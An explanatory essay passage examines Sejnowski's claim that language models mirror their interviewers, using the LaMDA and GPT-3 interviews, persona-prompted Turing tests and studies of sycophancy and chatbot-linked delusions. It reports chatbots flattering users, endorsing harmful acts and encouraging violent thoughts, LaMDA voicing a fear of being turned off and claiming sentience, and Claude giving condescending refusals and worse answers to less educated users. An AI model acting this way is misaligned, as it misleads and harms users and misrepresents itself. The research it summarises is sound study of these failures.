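Agüera y Arcas was more cautious about LaMDA's descriptions of itself. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, he recalled asking it whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. LaMDA replied that it had consciousness and feelings. He wrote that this proved nothing, and that the model's training explained the reply. After the main training on web pages, Google had fine-tuned LaMDA on a few thousand turns of conversation that human raters had marked for being sensible and specific. A rater who asked about its favourite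 island would mark down "I don't know" and reward "Hawaii". LaMDA had therefore learned to state preferences it could not have, which he called "bullshitting". He still thought the model understood things in any sense that a test could check, and that no test could establish whether its feelings were real.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his books on minds and machines, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-3. He and his colleague David Bender asked it absurd questions, and he reported the results in The Economist under the title *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. According to GPT-3's answers, the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, the Golden Gate Bridge had been "transported for the second time across Egypt" in October 2016, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for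 breakfast, and a violin would break into four parts if someone dropped a jelly bean on it. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He argued that most people never discover this because they ask ordinary questions, whose answers are somewhere in the training text. He did not expect a conscious machine for decades, but asked readers not to hold him to that. The online post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records that he became much more worried about the abilities of such systems in 2023.

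The third interviewer, Blake Lemoine, was a Google engineer whose job was to check LaMDA for prejudice, for example against particular religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022). He came to believe that it was a person. In the transcript that Lemoine (2022) published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, LaMDA says that it is aware of its existence, meditates every day and has a "very deep fear of being turned off", which it compares to death. It also says that it enjoys time with friends and family. Lemoine challenged invented claims of this kind by asking why LaMDA described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, and it answered that it was trying to empathise.

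Google rejected Lemoine's claim and put him on paid leave. Agüera y Arcas was one of the two managers who had investigated and dismissed it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial sentience* (2022). The Economist pointed out that it was not clear what Lemoine meant by "sentience", which can mean the ability to feel sensations or something closer to a human mind.

Sejnowski's paper appeared seven weeks after Agüera y Arcas's essay in The Economist. He asked why intelligent people had come away from similar machines with such different opinions, and suggested that the machines had responded differently because each person had brought something different to the conversation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hofstadter used GPT-3, while the two Google employees used LaMDA, which had extra training in conversation. The Google employees also disagreed about nearly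 the same evidence. Both got answers from LaMDA claiming that it was conscious, but only one believed them, so the two differed in how they judged the answers.

### What a change of prompt did

Sejnowski responded by putting some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 again. He first introduced them with a sentence calling the model "a highly intelligent question answering bot". The answers differed in detail but were just as foolish. He then added a sentence saying that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions.

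| Text before the questions | Record for walking across the Channel | Bridge's second trip across Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| None printed by Hofstadter | 18 hours 33 minutes | October 2016 |
| Plain description of the bot | 10 hours 33 minutes | 1978 |
| The same, with the promise to reply "Nonsense" | Nonsense | Nonsense |

Both of Sejnowski's versions also include a sensible question, about where the 1992 Olympics took place, and the correct answer, Barcelona. GPT-3's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the text it was given changed. Sejnowski calls supplying such text "priming". In later lecture slides, he describes it as a form of one-shot learning, which means picking up a new behaviour from a single example.

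Two other prompts were more demanding. One required GPT-3 to give reasons when it called a question nonsense, and the other dealt with counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen if the facts were different. Reasons are better evidence of understanding than the label alone, because a program could attach the label to any question that combined words in an unusual way. But a model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

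Sejnowski returned to counterfactuals after Noam Chomsky argued in the New York Times in March 2023 that real thinking requires them. Chomsky's example was an apple that falls when someone lets go of it. He wrote that a thinker can explain that any such object would fall and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. In the lecture slides, Sejnowski asks a GPT model about these steps one at a time. The model attributes the apple's fall to gravity without being asked for the cause, does the same for other objects, and predicts that things would float away without gravity. The answers are right, but people have written about falling apples many times, and Sejnowski's questions led the model through Chomsky's argument.

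Others had also told GPT-3 that it could reject a question. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, GPT-3 was instructed to answer nonsense with "yo be real". This also worked on absurd questions, and some participants thought that it refuted Hofstadter. Another participant disagreed, arguing that nonsense is far easier to detect after a warning that it may appear.

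The commenter guessed that a model expects about one question in 10,000 to be nonsense if nobody has warned it, and about one in three after a warning. Suppose that it needs to be 80% sure before it says so, which is odds of 4 to 1. The evidence in the question itself then has to multiply the starting odds by

4 ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000 without the warning

4 ÷ (1/2) = 8 with the warning

Crude clues, such as how rarely "Egypt" follows "transport" in sensible text, could supply a factor of 8. A factor of 40,000 would probably require some knowledge of what bridges and countries are. On this argument, Hofstadter's test was the harder one, and GPT-3 failed it.

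Another participant mixed difficult but genuine questions with the absurd ones. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and about the size of the house where Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American political writer, grew up. It seemed to treat everything it didn't know as nonsense. A third participant changed the settings so that the program compared many possible answers and chose the most likely. GPT-3 then said there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, but it also dismissed a sensible question about fitting elephants into a car. Someone else pointed out that the Channel question has an answer of sorts, since an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.

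Sejnowski's prompts showed that Hofstadter was too quick to say that there were "no concepts" behind GPT-3's answers. The added sentence said that some questions might be nonsense, but not which ones, so GPT-3 must have contributed something to identifying them. But two absurd questions are too few to show how reliably it could do this, and it had not done so without the added instruction. According to a later comment in the forum discussion, ChatGPT rejected Hofstadter's questions without any special instruction.

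### Personas and paths through text

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It takes all the text so far and gives every possible next word a score. A higher score makes a word more likely:

P(word) = e^(score/T) / Σ e^(score/T)

where the sum runs over all possible words. The program picks a word with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. The formula is the Boltzmann distribution from Sejnowski's early work with Hinton, with the score in place of negative energy and T again acting as a temperature. Sejnowski's slides show its effect on sentences that begin "The sky is". At a temperature of 0.5 the model writes that the sky is blue or overcast. At a temperature of 5 it starts with a clear sky and ends with dolphins deciding "to give up their vertical quest".

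The scores depend on all the preceding text, so an extra sentence in the prompt can reverse an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two options, an invented date that scores 4 after the plain prompt and "Nonsense", which scores 0. At T = 1, the date has a probability of 98%. If the extra sentence raises the score of "Nonsense" to 8, the date's probability falls to 2%.

Sejnowski describes a conversation as a path through the space of text that the model has learned. The prompt sets where the path begins. Each question and answer then becomes part of the text that shapes the next answer, so a conversation tends to continue in the same direction. This could also explain part of Hofstadter's result. As one of the LessWrong participants noted, if he asked all his questions in one session, GPT-3's first silly answer would have made further silly answers more likely.

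A vast number of people wrote the training text, as experts, cranks, novelists and lovers. Sejnowski told Kastner, in *La Jolla Scientist Calls Chatbot Behavior ‘Terra Incognita’* (2023), that a model has many personas available and "basically has to adopt one of them in order to respond". It adopts Hemingway's style when someone asks for a story like his, and it needs a scientist's point of view when someone asks a scientific question.

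Lemoine had noticed the same thing. At the end of the interview document he circulated inside Google, he described LaMDA as a system that "generates personas through which it talks to users" and said that the personas' properties could vary between conversations. He wondered whether each persona might be separately sentient. On Sejnowski's account, a simpler explanation is that Lemoine's questions had called up a character who claimed to be sentient.

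The transcript supports this. Lemoine invited LaMDA to work on a project about itself. Soon afterwards he said he assumed it wanted more of his colleagues to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA answered "Absolutely". He later asked it how to show off its sentience to colleagues, and told it that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. Asking LaMDA about the opposite assumption in the same friendly tone would have been a useful check, but the transcript contains no such question.

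The transcript is also a poor record of how the conversation went. Lemoine and a collaborator assembled it from nine conversations on 28 and 30 March 2022, sometimes changing the order. They did not change LaMDA's words, except to join some consecutive replies, but they rewrote some of their own prompts and marked these "edited". One of the edited prompts was the question that assumed LaMDA was sentient, so the published wording may not be what the model received.

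### The mirror and the rating test

This led Sejnowski to hypothesize, in the abstract of his paper, that what looks like intelligence in a language model may be "a mirror that reflects the intelligence of the interviewer". If so, he argued, the interviews may reveal more about the interviewers' intelligence and beliefs than about the models' intelligence.

Sejnowski compared the models to the Mirror of Erised in the first Harry Potter book, which shows people what they most want. Harry, an orphan, sees his dead parents. The headmaster warns him that the mirror gives "neither knowledge nor truth" and that people have wasted their lives in front of it. Lemoine's interview fits this comparison best, because he hoped to persuade others that LaMDA was a person and its replies enthusiastically supported that claim.

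The mirror comparison fits the other interviews less well. Hofstadter may have been glad to see GPT-3 fail, but it would have given the same answers to someone who asked the same questions hoping it would succeed. In later slides, Sejnowski added the case of Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist to whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love in February 2023. Roose had just told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and had asked to hear its secret. That helps to explain why the conversation turned intimate, but it does not show that he wanted a declaration of love. The idea of a path through text explains this case better than the idea that the model reflects what the user wants.

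Sejnowski also proposed a way to test the hypothesis. Human raters would read conversations and score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model. If the model mirrors the interviewer, the two sets of scores should be correlated. The paper does not report any results from this test.

In this test, separate raters should judge the interviewers' questions and the model's answers, ideally without seeing the other half, because an intelligent question may incline a reader to think better of the answer. The interviewers should all use the same model, which the three in the paper did not. Even then, a strong correlation would show only that the scores rise together. Suppose that four interviewers score 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the model's answers to them score 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.6. The correlation is perfect, but the model does well with everybody, whoever the interviewer is. The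 size of the change therefore matters as much as the correlation. A good tutor would also produce a correlation by speaking simply to a child and technically to a physicist, though the tutor's intelligence stays the same.

The Salk Institute's press release for the journal article, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), describes a different test, in which the chatbot must determine "how well the interviewer exhibits human intelligence". This is closer to a literal reversal of Turing's test, with the machine as judge, but it would measure how well a chatbot judges people rather than how closely it mirrors them, and a chatbot could be good at one and bad at the other. The press release also wrongly says that Sejnowski asked GPT-3 about walking the Channel and was told 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter had that exchange, and Sejnowski got 10 hours and 33 minutes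 when he repeated it.

### Three claims in one metaphor

When people say that a language model is a mirror, they may mean that prompts change its answers, that its apparent intelligence follows the user's, or that it has little intelligence of its own. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others, and Sejnowski is also much more committed to some than to others.

He states plainly that prompts change answers, which hardly anyone disputes, and the "Nonsense" experiment demonstrates it. This also accounts for his remark in the press release that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to another neuroscientist. He asks about neuroscience in a neuroscientist's vocabulary, so the model continues in the same way.

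Strictly, the mirror hypothesis is the claim that a language model's apparent intelligence follows its user's. Sejnowski presented it as a possibility in the paper, and in March 2023 he still described it to Kastner as "my hypothesis". The press release and his lecture slides state it without this qualification. One slide reads "LLMs mirror the intelligence of the interviewer", and adds in support that sophisticated questions get sophisticated answers and nonsensical questions get nonsensical ones.

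That argument uses the quality of a question to judge the intelligence of the person who asks it. But Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about minds, and GPT-3 gave him nonsense because he was deliberately trying to elicit it. Sejnowski then got better answers to the same questions by adding one sentence that anybody could have copied. Intelligent people may write better prompts on average, which would make the hypothesis true as a tendency. The three interviews cannot show this, because the interviewers were all accomplished and nobody measured their intelligence. Later studies with many users are better evidence.

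Sejnowski has not claimed that language models have little intelligence of their own, although some of his phrases can be read that way. The abstract suggests that their apparent intelligence may "in fact" be a reflection of the user's, which could mean that the models have none themselves. His former student Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist who founded the think tank Socos Labs, came closer to saying this when she told Kastner that people who chat with these systems fail to recognise that "they're the ones that they're chatting with". Sejnowski was more open in the same article, saying that the models were certainly not human and that what they are was "a scientific mystery of the first order".

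His next book, *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2024), also has a chapter on the interviews and another called "The Power of the Prompt". In its description of the book, the publisher asks whether the apparent intelligence is a mirror that "merely reflects" the interviewer's, but doesn't answer.

His experiments with GPT-3 count against the strongest reading, that the models only reflect what users put into them. GPT-3 had to infer that bridges do not travel across Egypt, and LaMDA had to supply the idea that Ramesh might be pleased to see Lucy disappointed. The prompt influenced which abilities the models showed, but those abilities came from training.

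## Does the evidence support the mirror claim?

The original evidence for the mirror hypothesis was three interviews with two different models. Sejnowski proposed a rating test but did not run it, and instead told readers that they could "informally score the three interviews and connect the dots". Three interviews are too few to show much. They have only six possible orders, so two unrelated sets of scores would rank them the same way one time in six.

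Other researchers have since gathered far more data on how a model's answers depend on the person asking. Few of them had Sejnowski's hypothesis in mind, but their results bear on it.

### The limits of a correlation

Suppose that somebody carries out Sejnowski's test with one model and four interviewers. The raters give the interviewers 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and give the model's replies to them 4, 5, 8 and 9. The interviewers' scores differ from their average of 6 by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The model's scores differ from their average of 6.5 by −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding them up gives 18, and the squared differences add up to 20 and 17, so the correlation is

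r = 18 / √(20 × 17) ≈ 0.98

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker support for the mirror hypothesis than it seems, because it ignores a model's average score, which would reflect the model's own ability. A better model that scored one point higher with every interviewer (5, 6, 9 and 10) would differ from its own average by exactly the same amounts, so the correlation would still be 0.98.

A straight line through the scores keeps that information:

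model's score = a + b × interviewer's score

Here b is how much the model gains from a better interviewer, and a is roughly what it would score with a very poor one. Both models have b = 0.9, but a is 1.1 for the first and 2.1 for the better one. A perfect mirror would have a = 0 and b = 1, and a model that did equally well with everybody would have b = 0. A good test would therefore report both numbers and include some tasks with no interviewer.

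### Do better prompts get better answers?

The largest data set comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand the answers. The average levels of prompts and answers correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and at 0.928 across Washington, D.C. and every US state except Wyoming. The two levels were also close within topics. Requests about software and their answers both averaged 13.8 years of schooling, while requests about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 years and their answers 9.4. Appel and colleagues concluded that Claude can give highly sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated.

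The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each point is the average of a whole country or state. Suppose country A has two conversations, one with a prompt at 8 years of schooling and an answer at 12, the other with a prompt at 12 and an answer at 8. Country B has the same pattern at 12 and 16 years. The average prompt and answer match exactly, at 10 years in country A and 14 in country B, although in both countries the simpler prompt got the more sophisticated answer. Real conversations are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the published correlations cannot rule it out. The evidence is also weaker because Claude rated both the prompts and the answers, and because the subject alone explains much of the match, since a question about a database and its answer both need technical words, whoever is asking.

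Years of schooling measure how hard a text is to read, not how good it is. By Claude's own estimate, it succeeded at 70% of the tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% of those at college level. The college-level tasks were probably harder, so this does not show that sophisticated prompts make answers worse, but it does show that a match in reading level is poor evidence of a match in quality. In a follow-up report that March, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful answers, which suggests that using a language model is partly a learned skill.

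An experiment can avoid the problem of subject matter by holding the questions fixed and changing only the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, did this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some on school science and some on common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant.

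Claude also refused to answer the less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, Claude said the terminology seemed outside the experience of somebody from a small village.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that a model can seem more or less intelligent depending on how intelligent its user seems. The biographies contained nothing about science or misconceptions, so Claude already had the right answers that it gave to some users but not to others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and newer models may behave differently.

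Sejnowski's own paper contains evidence against the mirror claim. He told GPT-3 "I am a neuroscientist", gave it a technical abstract about synapses, and asked for a summary that a second-grader could follow. The level of the answer depended on his request. He thought it was much better than anything he could have written for a child, "even though I am a lot smarter than GPT-3".

Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann came closer to a proper test by estimating the ability of the AI, of each person working alone, and of the same person working with the AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from which questions somebody gets right. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer follows the same S-shaped curve as in the Boltzmann machine, with ability minus difficulty in place of the energy gap. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should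 be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which summarises the study, ability alone and ability with AI were distinct traits. Theory of mind, the skill of working out what others know and want, predicted how well people did with the AI but not alone. At a theory-of-mind score of zero, access to the AI brought no detectable benefit, although the estimate was imprecise.

If a model simply reflected its user's intelligence, the people who did best on the tasks without the AI should also have done best with it, and one measure of ability would have been enough. The strict mirror hypothesis is therefore only partly right about intelligence. Answers vary with the user, especially in vocabulary and sometimes in accuracy, but how well the user communicates with the model seems to matter most.

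### Models that agree with everybody

Sejnowski's hypothesis covers both intelligence and beliefs, and the evidence supports it much better on beliefs. He wrote in 2022, "If you have a passionate view, the LLM will deepen your view." Researchers study this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 11,587 questions and statements about personal behaviour. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of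 them. When users described harmful behaviour, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work, the models that took a position endorsed it 47% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no significant difference, and neither did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

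Participants also trusted the flattering replies more and thought they were better. Any test of the mirror hypothesis that relies on ratings would have to allow for this, because interviewers who scored the model themselves would probably rate it higher for agreeing with them.

Still, "mirror" does not quite describe this behaviour. People who ask the forum for a verdict are unsure whether they behaved badly, so a mirror would have reflected their doubt. The models instead reassured about half of them. That is closer to the Mirror of Erised, which shows people what they want to see.

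Sycophancy comes partly from training. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Companies also have little commercial reason to remove a trait that brings customers back.

### Chatbots and delusions

In a few cases, agreement has done serious harm. Early in 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, has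 documented almost 300 such cases, and that journalists have linked at least 14 deaths to them.

People who are neither gullible nor unwell may also be at risk. Chandra and colleagues tested this by simulating a perfectly rational user, who weighs every piece of evidence correctly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user starts undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and wants to know whether it is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

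1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts. In the simulation vaccines really are safe, and each fact has a three in five chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being sycophantic, it picks or invents one that supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief.

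A fact that points to danger is more likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous, so the user multiplies her odds on danger by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

If she happens to voice a doubt in the first round, a sycophantic chatbot supports it, and her belief in danger rises from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice the doubt again, and a second round of support raises her belief to 69%. Each fact for danger multiplies her odds by 1.5, so once she has seen twelve more facts for danger than against it, her odds are about 130 to 1 and her belief is above 99%. The chatbot has no aim of its own in this model, and a user who voiced confidence first could just as easily spiral towards the truth.

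Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never led the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood. A chatbot that was always sycophantic did so half the time, and the danger was measurably higher than normal even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts reduced the problem without removing it. When the user voices the false view, at least one of two true facts will support it in

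1 − (3/5)² = 64%

of rounds, while an impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. Choosing among truths is enough to mislead her. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but some users still spiralled.

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work without any irrationality. It cannot show how often this happens in real life, because the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and gets all her evidence from the chatbot. People in the worst cases may have come close to that situation, as Torres did when he cut off his family.

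The best evidence of what happens in such conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The researchers had a language model check each message for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a sample of messages, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 21%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, as LaMDA had to Lemoine. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

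One of the logs clearly illustrates Sejnowski's point about prompts and personas. A user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot wrote one describing a "mythic, poetic, sensuous" character. The user pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then said the message had caused "emergent behavior", but the user and the chatbot had written the character together, and each new conversation began from it.

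The logs show that the chatbots often went along with users' delusions, but they cannot show whether a chatbot started a delusion or fed one that was already forming. The study also cannot show how common these patterns are, since it covers nineteen people who came forward because of harm and has no comparison group of ordinary users.

Companies have responded. In August 2025 OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathetic, refer people to services such as crisis hotlines, and send conversations for human review when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. Anthropic added restrictions to Claude, and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended role-play for under-18s. Moore and colleagues also report that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, and that 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic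 and delusional outputs" in December.

Hotlines and human review may help in an emergency, but a spiral can develop for weeks before anyone mentions harm. Greater empathy seems unlikely to help, because Cheng and colleagues found that the content of a reply mattered but its warmth did not. Reducing sycophancy would address the cause more directly, though Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that even rare sycophancy carries some risk.

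The evidence supports Sejnowski's hypothesis well for beliefs. Models often strengthen the views that people bring to them, as he said before ChatGPT existed. But the comparison with a mirror understates the danger, because models can also invent evidence and offer advice.

### A persona passes the Turing test

In the original interviews, the model supposedly reflected the intelligence of the same person who wrote the prompts. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, the researchers wrote the prompt, and somebody else, who could not see it, talked to the model.

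Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. One prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and included practical information such as recent news. The other prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, some judges talked to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows a short list of rules. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

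| Machine | With the persona | Without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | does not apply | 23% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed human more often than the real people did, but without the persona it lost almost two games in three. In a later round with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, and ELIZA won 17%.

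The weakest form of the mirror idea, that prompts change answers, is therefore beyond doubt. A few lines of text doubled GPT-4.5's success, a far larger demonstration than Sejnowski's two nonsense questions. The judges' characteristics mattered much less. Their age, knowledge of language models and experience with chatbots had no consistent effect on how often they were right. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about life on their own campus. Nobody measured the judges' intelligence, so this does not directly test the mirror hypothesis, but it suggests that a hidden prompt can shape a conversation more than the person having it.

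The experiment gives some support to a reverse Turing test. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a conversational partner fits the judge's expectations of people and machines. On that view, the verdicts reveal a good deal about the judges' beliefs, as Sejnowski suggested the three interviews did, but not about their intelligence.

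### Is the ability already there?

Defenders of language models often answer the mirror claim by saying that a good prompt only brings out an ability the model already has. The persona prompt seems to support this, because it described the sort of person GPT-4.5 should be but contained none of the replies that fooled the judges. Jones and Bergen add that every AI system needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a persona prompt. People also perform differently when told what is wanted, but they still need the ability to do it.

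The reply has weaknesses, however. Jones and Bergen concede that the models did not work out how to seem human on their own, even though the shorter prompt told them to try. Knowing what a situation calls for is part of intelligence, and here the researchers supplied that knowledge. They had also tried five prompts and seven models before choosing the best combinations. They tested these combinations in new games, so luck cannot explain the result, but the researchers deserve some of the credit for choosing them.

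A prompt can also contain more of the answer than its writer realises. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Lemoine's leading questions may have cued LaMDA in a similar way. Language models can be tested as Hans was, by checking whether they still succeed when the person asking doesn't know the answer.

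*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. The half who could use a language model named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. One case was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. None of the 34 students without a model put it first, but 29 of the 34 with one did. Since the groups were randomly assigned, it is very unlikely that the students with a model already knew the answer, so the model must have supplied something that most of them lacked.

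*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which members of the public fared much worse. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than those without a model.

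The experiment supports both sides of the argument. The models clearly had the ability, as the defenders say, but they showed it fully only when doctors had written a complete account of the symptoms, which made a very good prompt. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. But prompts do not explain the whole loss, because much of it came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when the participant failed to choose it. The models also did not mirror users consistently. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

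Experiments on people working with AI also count against the idea that people supply most of the intelligence. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of such experiments, found that people gained much more from AI when the AI alone was better at the task than they were. When the person alone was better, adding AI brought no clear gain. If the ability came mostly from the user, the AI should have had little ability of its own to add.

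Mathematics provides the strictest version of the Clever Hans check. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem mathematicians posed in 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody could have hinted at the proof, because nobody had one. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the result does not depend on a reader's willingness to see intelligence in it.

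The strongest reading of the mirror claim, that language models have little intelligence of their own, is false. Sejnowski's experiments with GPT-3 had already made it doubtful. The reply about good prompts is right about where the ability comes from, but it can make the user's part sound trivial. The people in Bean and colleagues' experiment could not draw out the models' ability, so it was of little use to them.

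## What did Sejnowski say language models lacked, and have they gained it?

Language models have real abilities, but Sejnowski did not think skill with language could make a machine autonomous. In his 2022 paper on the reverse Turing test, he compared them to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew but was hard to control. He called human verbal intelligence the tip of an iceberg, with the brain systems that keep a person alive in changing conditions beneath it. He calls the machine equivalent artificial general autonomy, meaning AI that can set goals, learn and survive in the world without constant human upkeep. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still fall short, because it does nothing until someone prompts it.

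Sejnowski listed seven things that language models would need. He did not say what would count as having any of them, so the verdicts below depend on how strictly one reads him.

| What the models needed | What he drew on in the brain | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and motivation | Basal ganglia | Partly met |
| Long-term memory | Hippocampus | Partly met |
| Continuity in long conversations | Slow chemical processes in neurons and synapses | Met, by another route |
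| Direct sensory experience | Senses that work together with movement | Partly met |
| A body | Distributed control of the muscles | Unmet |
| Independence from curated data and programmers | Systems for surviving in uncertain surroundings | Partly met |
| A long development | Slow maturing of the cortex | Unmet |

### Goals and rewards

The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help choose the next action. Signals travel from the cortex to the basal ganglia and back, and each trip adds a step to a sequence of movements, words or thoughts. Dopamine's prediction errors teach the basal ganglia which steps lead to rewards. A language model also has a loop, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Sejnowski proposed adding reward learning to that loop. His precedent was TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that reached championship level at backgammon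 by playing against itself and learning to predict the outcome from each position.

Suppose a model working on a proof can continue with either a familiar phrase, which scores 3, or an unusual step, which scores 2. At a temperature of 1, it picks the familiar phrase 73% of the time. Now suppose it has also learned how often each choice leads to a finished proof, and this adds 0 to the familiar phrase's score and 2 to the unusual step's. The totals are then 3 and 4, so the model picks the unusual step 73% of the time.

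AI companies have since made reward learning a standard part of training. The model tries a mathematical or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In CXOTalk's *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work*, an interview from around the time of his 2024 book, Sejnowski said that teaching models to break problems into steps in this way had raised their performance in mathematics from 20% to 80%. This design differs from the brain's. The model stores what it learns from reward in the same weights as everything else it knows, and it stops learning when training ends, whereas a person's basal ganglia keep learning for life.

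The models still lack goals of their own in Sejnowski's sense. An agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a long task, chooses many of its own intermediate steps, but a person or a company normally sets the task. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) contrasts this with animals, whose curiosity leads them to explore without outside reward, and says current AI works in a "narrow reactive mode". That is too harsh on an agent that can plan hours of work, but nobody has given such a system anything like hunger or a need for safety. A research programme in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which Sejnowski helped to draft, places robots with internal goals ten to twenty years away. Such goals would also make the system harder to control.

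### Memory

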